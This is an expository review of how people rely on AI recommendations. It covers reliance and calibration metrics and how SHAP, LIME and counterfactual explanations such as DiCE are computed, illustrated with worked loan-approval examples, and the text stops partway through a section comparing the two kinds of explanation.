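# Counterfactual explanations, feature attributions and human reliance on AI recommendations

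## Deciding with an AI recommendation, and what counts as relying on it well

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use AI systems to recommend decisions, which a person then follows or overrules. This arrangement is appealing largely because people are expected to catch the system's mistakes. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that people often cannot tell a right recommendation from a wrong one, so they accept some wrong recommendations and reject some right ones.

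Explanations are one proposed remedy, because people who could see what drove a recommendation might notice more easily when something was wrong. Researchers have developed many ways to explain a model's output, and two of the most common work quite differently.

Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application for €20,000. The applicant has a monthly income of €2,400, existing debts of €9,000 and fourteen months in the current job. An AI system recommends rejection. The loan officer is the decision-maker, and the applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. If the screen shows only "reject", the officer has an unexplained recommendation, which experiments commonly use as the control condition.

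A **feature attribution** gives each input a score for how much it raised or lowered the model's output. For this applicant, the scores might show that the debts counted most towards rejection, the short time in the job also counted towards rejection, and the income counted slightly towards approval.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the inputs that would have led the model to give a different output. For this applicant, it might say, "If your debts had been €5,000 instead of €9,000, the model would have recommended approval."

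Both explanations describe the model, but the officer has to judge whether this applicant would repay. An explanation could help the officer make more correct decisions, estimate more accurately how good the system is, or follow the system only when it is right. It may provide one of these benefits without the others, so any comparison of the two kinds of explanation depends on which benefit researchers measure and how.

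### Reliance, trust and calibration

Appropriate reliance means following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Following a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. For example, a loan officer overrelies by following a recommendation to reject an applicant who would have repaid. A bank rarely finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, which is one reason experimenters usually work with past cases whose outcomes they already know.

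Researchers were concerned about how people rely on automation before modern AI. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that much of the later research builds on, Lee and See (2004) used "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities. They treated trust as separate from both. They defined it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable, and distinguished it from reliance, which is what the person then does.

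Trust and reliance do not always go together. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that the advice is still the best option available. The same customer might trust an adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow advice, regardless of how much they trust its source.

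Questionnaires are therefore a weak substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately (r = .425) with how often they went along with the AI, accounting for less than a fifth of the variation in agreement. Some studies also use "reliance" for a stated intention. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares two decision-support interfaces for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance" as participants' willingness to use the system for later decisions.

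Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts or follows a system and how often it is right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, stress that improving calibration is a different goal from raising trust. A notice that the system is highly accurate may lead the loan officer to accept more of its recommendations, whether or not they are right. With better calibration, the officer would accept more recommendations when the system is likely to be right and fewer when it is likely to be wrong.

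"Calibration" also has two other meanings. A model's confidence scores are well calibrated if it is right in about 80% of the cases where it gives 80% confidence, for example. A person's own probability estimates are well calibrated if, say, about 80% of the applicants to whom the officer gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay. An officer could be excellent at forecasting repayment and still follow a mediocre system far too often, or could forecast badly but have a fair idea of how good the system is. When a study reports "improved calibration", the term may have any of these three meanings.

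### Measures for estimates and probabilities

Some experiments ask people for a number, such as the price of a house, and let them revise it after they see the AI's figure. Researchers then compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI figure − first estimate)

Suppose the loan officer values a house at €200,000, the AI puts it at €240,000, and the officer settles on €230,000. The officer has moved €30,000 of the €40,000 between the two figures, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure. The weight is below 0 if the person moves away from the AI's figure and above 1 if they overshoot it. It is undefined when the person's first estimate equals the AI's.

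*Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) compared feature attributions with counterfactuals in an experiment, measuring reliance by weight of advice and trust by questionnaire. The formula for weight of advice does not include the true price. The officer's move to €230,000 is a mistake if the house is worth €200,000, and too small if it is worth €240,000. A rise in the weight of advice is an improvement only when the AI's figure is closer to the truth than the person's own.

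When people state probabilities, the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A loan officer who gives an applicant an 80% chance of repaying scores 0.04 if the applicant repays and 0.64 if the applicant defaults. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

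The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well people separate good cases from bad ones. If 70% of applicants repay, an officer who gives every applicant a 70% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but cannot tell a good applicant from a bad one. A better score may mean that people have become better calibrated or better at separating the cases, and the score alone does not distinguish between the two.

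### One hundred yes/no cases

For yes/no decisions, the most direct way to measure reliance is to calculate acceptance rates separately for right and wrong recommendations. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. The same counts give the accuracy of the final decisions, which are correct when people accept a right recommendation or reject a wrong one.

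An invented example shows why both rates matter. Suppose three groups of people decide 100 cases with an AI that is right in 70 of them. The first group sees only the AI's recommendations, the second also sees explanation A with each recommendation, and the third sees explanation B instead.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 70) | 63 | 56 | 42 |
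| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 30) | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 74 | 60 |

Measuring only overreliance would miss the difference between explanations A and B. Both cut it from 70% to 40%, which means people override nine more wrong recommendations than before. With A, people also override seven more right ones, so the number of correct decisions rises by two. With B, they override twenty-one more right ones, so it falls by twelve.

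The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations helps explain the difference. Without an explanation, people accept 90% of right recommendations and 70% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. With A, the gap widens to 40 points. With B, it stays at 20 because people become more sceptical of all recommendations without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

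A fall in overreliance therefore has to be read together with the change in underreliance, and the exchange rate between them depends on how good the AI is. When the AI is right in 70 cases of 100, each percentage point off the overreliance rate saves 0.3 decisions and each point added to the underreliance rate costs 0.7. Overreliance has to fall by more than 2.3 points for every point that underreliance rises, or accuracy drops. For an AI that is right 90% of the time the figure is 9 points. At that level even explanation A would do harm if people accepted and rejected at the same rates as before: they would get 78 decisions right with it and 84 without. (This treats all errors as equally costly. A bank that loses more from a default than from a missed customer would weigh them differently.)

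Explanation B resembles real designs. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether its performance was high or low. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes the same two effects for cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice.

Conversely, the overall score can rise because people accept more advice, whether or not it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the researchers looked at correct and incorrect advice separately, they found no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

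This kind of result is more likely when the AI is much more accurate than the people in the study. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on spotting deceptive reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Anything that made people more willing to accept the AI's answer would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them judge any individual review.

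### What people would have decided alone

Split acceptance rates don't show what the person thought before seeing the recommendation. An officer who had already decided to reject the applicant when the AI recommended rejection has accepted the recommendation, but may not have relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues consider this a serious gap, partly on ethical grounds, because they see a large difference between someone who erred because of the AI's recommendation and someone who would have made the same error unaided.

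Their solution is to have people decide first, then show the recommendation, then let them revise. They set aside the cases where the first answer already matched the AI's, and compute two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right recommendation / cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

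Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whether to follow the AI or their own judgment would score 1 on each. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), which uses both measures, notes that low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance on the AI and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance.

Extending the example of 100 cases shows what the ratios add. Suppose people working alone are right in 40 of the 70 cases where the AI is right and 20 of the 30 where it is wrong, for a total of 60. Suppose also that nobody who initially agrees with the AI changes their mind. That leaves 50 cases of disagreement, with the AI right in 30 and the person right in 20.

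| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to a right recommendation (of 30) | 23 | 16 | 2 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Right first answers kept (of 20) | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without an explanation, people accept 21 wrong recommendations. In ten of these cases they had already made the same mistake, and in the other eleven the AI changed their minds. Explanation B now looks even worse, because people who see it switch in only four cases, twice for the better and twice for the worse. They finish with 60 correct decisions, the same number they would have reached without the AI.

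Schemmer and colleagues also propose that people display appropriate reliance, with respect to performance, only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The group without explanations meets this standard, with 72 correct decisions against 70 for the AI alone and 60 for the person alone, even though it accepts 70% of the wrong recommendations. "Appropriate reliance" can thus mean a property of single decisions or a level of joint performance, and a group can do well on one and poorly on the other.

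These ratios have become common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Among the simpler measures, thirteen studies reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance, so researchers more often leave out underreliance, the measure that separates explanation A from explanation B.

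However, a ratio is undefined for a participant who never encounters the relevant kind of disagreement, and unstable for one who encounters only two or three cases. The method also requires participants to answer before they see the recommendation, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review collected this first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many workplaces the recommendation is on the screen from the start, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, so the measurement may alter the behaviour under study.

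All of these measures also need a recommendation that is plainly right or wrong, or at least a figure to compare with the truth, which classifiers and price predictors supply. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that the measures fail for chatbots, whose answers may be partly right and whose influence builds up over a conversation. It is not obvious, for example, whether a user who accepts a language model's argument but rejects its conclusion has relied on it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the output people keep, how often they check it, and whether they achieve their goals.

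### How much reliance would be best

Counting right and wrong acceptances means judging people in hindsight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think this leads to contradictions. In the 50 disagreements above, the AI is right 30 times. A person who can't tell when the AI is right would do best to side with it every time, and would get 70 of the 100 cases right. Under the usual definition, this sensible policy would count as 100% overreliance.

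They define the reliance level instead as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is what a perfectly rational decision-maker would adopt with the same information, and it depends on how much that information reveals about who is right. In the example, it is 100% when the person has no clues. If the person always knew who was right, it would be 60%, and the person would make 90 correct decisions. In the other ten cases, the person and the AI make the same mistake.

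This lets Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They separate the two by calculating the best score a rational decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real participants did.

For simplicity, the benchmark here is perfect knowledge, which would give a score of 90. People without an explanation side with the AI in 34 of the 50 disagreements. The best possible score at that rate is 86, so they lose four decisions by following the AI too often and fourteen by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. People with explanation B side with the AI in only four disagreements. The best possible score at that rate is 64, so 26 of their 30 lost decisions come from following the AI too rarely.

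The two kinds of loss may call for different remedies. People who misjudge how often the AI is right may only need its accuracy figures. People who know the figures but fail to use the details of each case may need better incentives, a prompt to think, or a clearer display of the information.

Guo and colleagues observe that, in this framework, a fully rational decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, because it only reworks information already in the case and the recommendation. If a feature attribution or a counterfactual improves the loan officer's decisions, it does so by making that information easier for a real person to use.

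## How feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are computed

What an explanation makes easier to see depends on the calculation behind it. A loan model with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.60 × missed payments − 0.03 × debt

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and the system recommends approval when the score reaches 1.0. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, has missed two payments and owes $20,000. This applicant's score is 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the system recommends rejection. The average applicant earns $50,000, has missed one payment, owes $10,000 and scores 1.6.

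A feature attribution divides the difference between 0.2 and 1.6 among the three inputs. A counterfactual explanation gives changes to the inputs that would raise the score from 0.2 to at least 1.0.

### SHAP and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings according to what each player adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to build SHAP. The features are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output. The attribution for feature i is:

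φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. F is the full set of features, and |F| is the number of features in it. f(S) is the output someone would expect from the model if they knew the applicant's values only for the features in S. When S is empty, this is the average output, 1.6. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when they also learn the value of feature i.

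That change can depend on what the person already knows, so the formula averages it over every order in which they could learn the features. The factorials give each group S its weight, which is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Three features have six possible orders. Income comes first in two of them, so the empty group gets a weight of 1/3. It comes second in two more, once after missed payments and once after debt, so each of those groups gets 1/6. It comes last in the remaining two, so the group containing both other features gets 1/3.

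For the rejected applicant, learning the income first lowers the expected score from 1.6 to 1.1. Learning about the missed payments then lowers it to 0.5, and learning about the debt lowers it to 0.2. The attributions are −0.5 for income, −0.6 for missed payments and −0.3 for debt. Every other order gives the same three numbers, because this model is a weighted sum and the calculation treats the features as independent. Lundberg and Lee note that under those conditions, each attribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the average. For debt, that is −0.03 × (20 − 10) = −0.3.

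Real features are rarely independent. Suppose people who earn $40,000 miss 1.5 payments on average. Learning the applicant's income first would then lower the expected score to 0.8, because we would also expect more missed payments. In that order, income gets −0.8 and missed payments only −0.3, although the model has not changed. Lundberg and Lee treat independence as an optional simplification, so the same applicant can get different SHAP scores depending on whether the software assumes independence.

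The main argument for Shapley values is a proof that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only they have all three of the following properties. First, the attributions and the average output add up to the model's actual output. Second, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its attribution does not fall. These properties concern how the scores relate to the model, so they don't show whether the scores help anyone make a decision.

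The number of groups doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty features, so exact calculation quickly comes to require a lot of computation. Software usually estimates the values from a sample of groups instead.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. When the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the attributions.

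### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, doubted that local approximations such as LIME would help a layperson. They fitted straight lines to a curved function of one input, around the same point but over ranges of different widths. Some lines sloped up and others down, so the apparent effect of the input depended on the range.

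Their alternative runs the usual training procedure in reverse. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output reaches a chosen target. They look for the altered input x′ that solves:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data x′, and y′ is the target output, which is 1.0 in the loan example. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and d(x, x′) penalizes distance from the real data. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the squared term. In practice, a program solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several random starting points because any single search can get stuck on a poor solution.

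The distance adds up the change in each feature, divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

To find the MAD of income, one takes the median income in the data, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less when people vary widely on that feature. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate. (The formula needs a patch when more than half of the people share the same value, because the MAD is then zero.)

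Suppose the MADs are $8,000 for income, one missed payment and $5,000 for debt. Changing any of these features by its MAD then adds one unit of distance. The applicant needs another 0.8 points. One unit of distance adds 0.60 points through fewer missed payments, 0.40 through higher income and 0.15 through lower debt, so missed payments are the best place to start.

Removing one missed payment raises the score to 0.8, which is 0.2 points short of what the applicant needs. Removing the second would raise it to 1.4, more than necessary, but missed payments only come in whole numbers. An extra $4,000 of income supplies the remaining 0.2 points and adds 0.5 to the distance, while removing the second missed payment would add 1. The nearest counterfactual is therefore one missed payment and an income of $44,000, at a distance of 1.5. Having no missed payments or an income of $56,000, with nothing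 else changed, would also reverse the result, but each is at a distance of 2.

Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to show how much the distance measure matters. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. With ordinary squared distances, the search mostly altered the earlier grades, which have a much narrower range than the exam scores, and gave one student a counterfactual grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4. It also assigned race values such as 0.3, although the data coded race as 0 or 1. To prevent this, they ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the nearer result. When they scaled distances by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the earlier grades stayed the same. The counterfactuals for two Black students included a change of race, which showed that the model's predictions for them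 depended on race.

### Whom the method was meant to help

Wachter and colleagues wrote about what the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to know about automated decisions that affect them. They proposed that an explanation should help people understand why a decision was made, contest it, and see what would have to change to get a better result in future. For example, a rejected applicant who learns that a low recorded income led to the rejection can check whether the record is right and, if it is, judge whether to apply again after a pay rise.

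They argued that counterfactuals could do all this without disclosing the model's inner workings, which few laypeople could follow and which companies often want to keep secret. They also acknowledged that counterfactuals are not enough for people who need to understand how a system functions or who want statistical evidence of bias. For example, race may have affected a decision even if no counterfactual changes the applicant's race.

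All three aims serve the decision subject. Showing counterfactuals to a loan officer who is deciding whether to follow a recommendation is a later extension of the method. The officer can already change the decision and needs to know whether the recommendation is good.

### DiCE and sets of counterfactuals

A single counterfactual may be of little use to the person who receives it. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, for instance. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed DiCE to produce several at once. It minimises:

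average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

DiCE measures diversity by computing 1 / (1 + distance) for every pair of counterfactuals, arranging the results in a matrix and taking its determinant. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of the value for that pair, so identical counterfactuals score 0. With the distances used above, "income of $56,000" and "no missed payments" are 4 units apart and score 0.96. Two counterfactuals that differ only by $1,000 in income score about 0.21.

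DiCE also lets people set a permitted range for each feature, such as a ceiling on income, or specify which features may change. Wachter and colleagues' squared term penalises a score of 1.4 for overshooting a target of 1.0, whereas DiCE applies no penalty once the output is safely past the threshold. A final step in DiCE restores numerical features to their original values where this preserves the new result, so that each counterfactual changes fewer features.

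In tests on four datasets about income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were distinct and changed the model's output, even when Mothilal and colleagues requested ten. Simpler methods returned more duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. Making the counterfactuals diverse also moved them further from the original case. Some were hard to act on. The suggestions for earning over $50,000 included getting married, and one bail applicant would have received bail if they had been white.

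Mothilal and colleagues also estimated how much a person could learn about the model from the counterfactuals, using a simple algorithm in place of a person. The algorithm labelled each new case according to whether it was closer to the original or to a counterfactual. With no more than ten counterfactuals, it predicted the model's behaviour near the original about as well as LIME's linear model, which used 5,000 samples. The counterfactuals therefore contain useful information about the model, though people may not extract it as the algorithm did.

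DiCE remains a standard tool. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) recommends it for finance and healthcare, and also describes a newer generator, CFNOW. CFNOW first finds any change that reverses the classification, then brings the changed input closer to the original. It works on images and text as well as tables.

### What the loan officer can learn from each

Paying off all $20,000 of the applicant's debt raises the score only to 0.8, which is still too low for approval. An officer might reasonably conclude otherwise from the debt attribution of −0.3, which is about a fifth of the gap between the applicant's score and the average. But the attribution compares the applicant's debt with average debt and contains no information about the approval threshold.

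Suppose the officer suspects that one of the two missed payments is a recording error and queries the model with one missed payment instead of two. The score is again 0.8, so the error would not change the recommendation. If both were errors, the score would be 1.4 and the recommendation would be approval. An officer who knew the threshold could have worked out the first answer from the attributions by adding 0.6 back to 0.2. This shortcut works only because the model is a weighted sum and the average applicant missed exactly one payment.

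Neither explanation shows whether the applicant would repay. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes what a belief depends on, whether or not the belief is sound. Someone might trust a person only because that person is a Capricorn. The counterfactual "I would not have trusted them otherwise" would be true, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, if the loan model gives missed payments twice the weight it should, SHAP and the counterfactual search will both reproduce that weight accurately. The officer needs some knowledge of lending to notice that it is too high.

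### Explaining predictions and explaining decisions

The debt example is a mild case of a problem that Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) describe in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. They argue that importance weights, their term for feature attributions, explain a model's prediction but not the decision a system makes with it. A feature can have a large effect on the prediction without affecting the decision.

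Their clearest example has three yes/no features, A, B and C, all present. The score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, which is 22 in this case, and the system acts when the score is at least 1. The Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so C looks most important. But C never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when A or B is present, and either of those is already enough to reach 1.

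One could respond by calculating attributions for the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that this still leaves out something important, because three quite different systems then produce the same attributions:

| Scoring rule | Attributions for A, B and C | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + 10AC + 10BC | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing both A and B |
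| AB | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing either A or B |
| A + B − 2AB − AC − BC + 3ABC | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing any one of A, B or C |

Under the last rule, C has an attribution of zero even though removing it would reverse the decision. C pushes the decision one way in some orders and the opposite way in others, and these effects cancel out when averaged.

Their own counterfactuals replace features with a default, such as the average, whereas Wachter and colleagues search for the nearest successful values. An explanation is a set of replacements that changes the decision, and every replacement in the set must be needed. In the loan model, setting any one of the applicant's inputs to the average leaves the score below 1.0, but setting any two brings it to 1.0 or more. Each of the three pairs is therefore an explanation, and debt appears in two of them. With the same defaults, the three features have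 equal Shapley values for the decision, although missed payments have twice the attribution of debt for the score.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues then used real loan data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, to train a model that predicted default. They simulated a system that refused credit when the predicted risk was above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature in all four refusals they examined. Two of these applicants had the same leading features, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had fifteen, with only one in common. For the second applicant, either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough to get credit. When the researchers lowered the risk threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both. When they treated those two features as the only ones that could change, SHAP gave each a value of 0.5 at both thresholds.

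They also found that SHAP's results can change from run to run. In a simulated advertising system that used people's Facebook Likes to guess their age, they ran SHAP five times for one user with 64 Likes. Only one page, Paul McCartney's, was among the top three every time. Getting a stable list took eight times as many samples. Their search for counterfactuals gave the same result on every run and took a tenth of a second.

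The mathematical examples are sound, but they were built to separate scores from decisions, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP was never designed to explain decisions. The argument is strongest when a system turns a score into a yes or no and a person wants to know what would reverse that decision. A loan officer who weighs the score against other evidence may also want to know what raised or lowered the score. A price predictor has no threshold, so somebody has to choose a target price before a counterfactual can be computed.

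### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal et al., 2020), DiCE's creators and Divyat Mahajan treat the two kinds of explanation as complementary. They connect the two by asking how necessary and how sufficient a feature's value is for the model's output. The value is necessary to the extent that changing it, with everything else held constant, changes the output. It is sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the output, however the other features change.

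Counterfactual methods look for necessary feature values by searching for changes that reverse the result. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME are closer to measuring sufficiency, because they estimate how far a value pushes the model towards its output across many settings of the other features. An ideal explanation would be both necessary and sufficient, but complex models rarely have one, so Mothilal and colleagues replace the yes/no tests for necessity and sufficiency with proportions.

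In the loan model, income and missed payments both pass the necessity test, because a large enough change in either would lead to approval. Debt fails the test because changing it alone would not. None of the three is sufficient for rejection, since changing the other two could still lead to approval. Missed payments have the largest attribution, but two missed payments do not guarantee a rejection.

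Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues measured the necessity and sufficiency of features on three standard datasets by restricting what a counterfactual generator could change. To test necessity, they let the generator change only one feature and counted how often it succeeded. To test sufficiency, they locked that feature and let the generator change everything else. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing any one of the top three features from LIME or SHAP produced a counterfactual less than half of the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time. On two of the datasets, locking a top feature made almost no difference.

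The comparison is somewhat uneven, because seventeen features offer many more ways to reverse a result than one does. Features with higher attributions also tended to be more necessary, so the rankings were not arbitrary. But a person who assumes that the "most important" feature decided the result will often be wrong.

Counterfactuals can also be used to compute attributions. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues generated several counterfactuals for each case and scored each feature by how often it changed. When DiCE generated the counterfactuals for the German data, these scores had a correlation of less than 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP. Two features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two in 98% of cases. The rankings differed even more between methods for a model that predicted hospital admissions from more than 200 features. DiCE ranked triage information first, LIME ranked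 the patient's main complaint first, and SHAP ranked demographics first, so a clinician's impression of the model could depend on which method was used.

Methods within each family also disagreed with one another. The scores from Wachter and colleagues' method agreed more with those from LIME and SHAP than with those from DiCE, which is also a counterfactual method. An experiment that compares "counterfactuals" with "attributions" therefore tests one method from each family.

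Other researchers have also used necessity and sufficiency to connect explanation methods. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) proposes a framework that covers logical, probabilistic and causal definitions of the two concepts, which can give different answers for the same feature. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes a more exact link with SHAP, in which each term in the Shapley sum measures how sufficient a feature is relative to one group of other features. This supports Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues' interpretation, although the final attribution is still an average of those terms.

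### Choosing one counterfactual from many

Every set of inputs that scores at least 1.0 is a counterfactual for the rejected applicant, so there are infinitely many. These are among the simplest:

| Changed inputs | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment, income of $44,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Income of $56,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No missed payments | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| One missed payment, debt of about $13,300 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
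| No debt, income of $44,000 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, worked with decision trees, for which they could list every counterfactual. They usually found several that were equally short, and considered it an open question which to show. In one example, the model rejected a loan request for £836 but would have accepted one for £663 or less, or for between £883 and £1,285. Someone who saw only one of these options would conclude that the loan was too large or too small, depending on which they saw.

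For the same model and applicant, the nearest counterfactual depends on how distance is scaled. In the loan model, if the MAD of income were above 12 instead of 8, the nearest counterfactual would be an income of $56,000 with the same number of missed payments. With ordinary squared distances and no scaling, it would be zero missed payments.

The choice of default matters just as much for Fernández-Loría and colleagues' method. Their four Lending Club applicants' loan amounts looked too high compared with the average borrower's, but normal compared with those of similar borrowers whom the system would approve. Under the second comparison, low income became the main reason for refusal. One applicant's income was about $9,000 below the overall average but about $32,600 below what the researchers' model predicted for a similar successful applicant.

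Most of these methods also change features as if they were independent, though a new job that pays $4,000 more might come with a move and a larger debt. Mothilal and colleagues suggest filtering out combinations that break known causal rules, such as gaining a degree while getting younger. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification, partly because they see counterfactuals as a guide to checking data, and a mistake in one record need not affect another.

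The best counterfactual therefore depends on what the person wants to do. An applicant planning to reapply needs changes that are still possible, which rules out erasing a missed payment. An applicant contesting the decision may want to see that counterfactual, because it identifies a record to check. Researchers have tried to improve on the nearest point by using interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values, and by asking users to rate the quality of counterfactuals.

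A loan officer checking the recommendation would benefit most from a counterfactual that points to an input likely to be wrong or misleading. Distance scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD) is a poor guide to such inputs, because it reflects how much applicants differ rather than how often their records contain mistakes.

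## Three views of which explanation helps a decision-maker

Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation would help someone in the loan officer's position. Some expect counterfactuals to make people question a recommendation, and others expect feature attributions to help people check it. Sceptics expect the choice to matter little, because neither kind shows whether the recommendation is right. Few people defend any of these views in full, and the arguments are spread across psychology, philosophy and computer science.

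### The case for counterfactuals

This argument begins with Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on a survey of more than 250 social science publications. It concluded that when people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls the event that happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil", terms that come from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

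People often leave the foil unspoken, but the right answer depends on it. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they mean rather than leaving it closed, but not if they mean rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice.

A loan officer who expected an approval wants to know why the model recommended rejection instead. "If the debts had been €5,000 instead of €9,000, the model would have recommended approval" answers that question directly. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for a legal purpose, but *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that they also fit Miller's account of everyday explanation because they are contrastive.

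Contrastive answers are also shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. A full explanation would also have to cover the eyes, the wings and everything else the program used. Miller argues that following a full explanation takes too much mental effort for most people, and that displaying a chain of causes is not the same as explaining. The same objection applies to a chart of twenty SHAP scores, because the officer still has to work out which scores made the difference between rejection and approval.

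The next premise is that an attribution can seem to support a recommendation someone has just seen. The officer reads "reject" and then a list headed by large debts and a short time in the job, which are both familiar reasons for refusing a loan. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which is sceptical about most explanations, warns that an attribution may feed confirmation bias if it matches people's intuitions. If it doesn't, people may find it easier to explain the mismatch away than to act on it.

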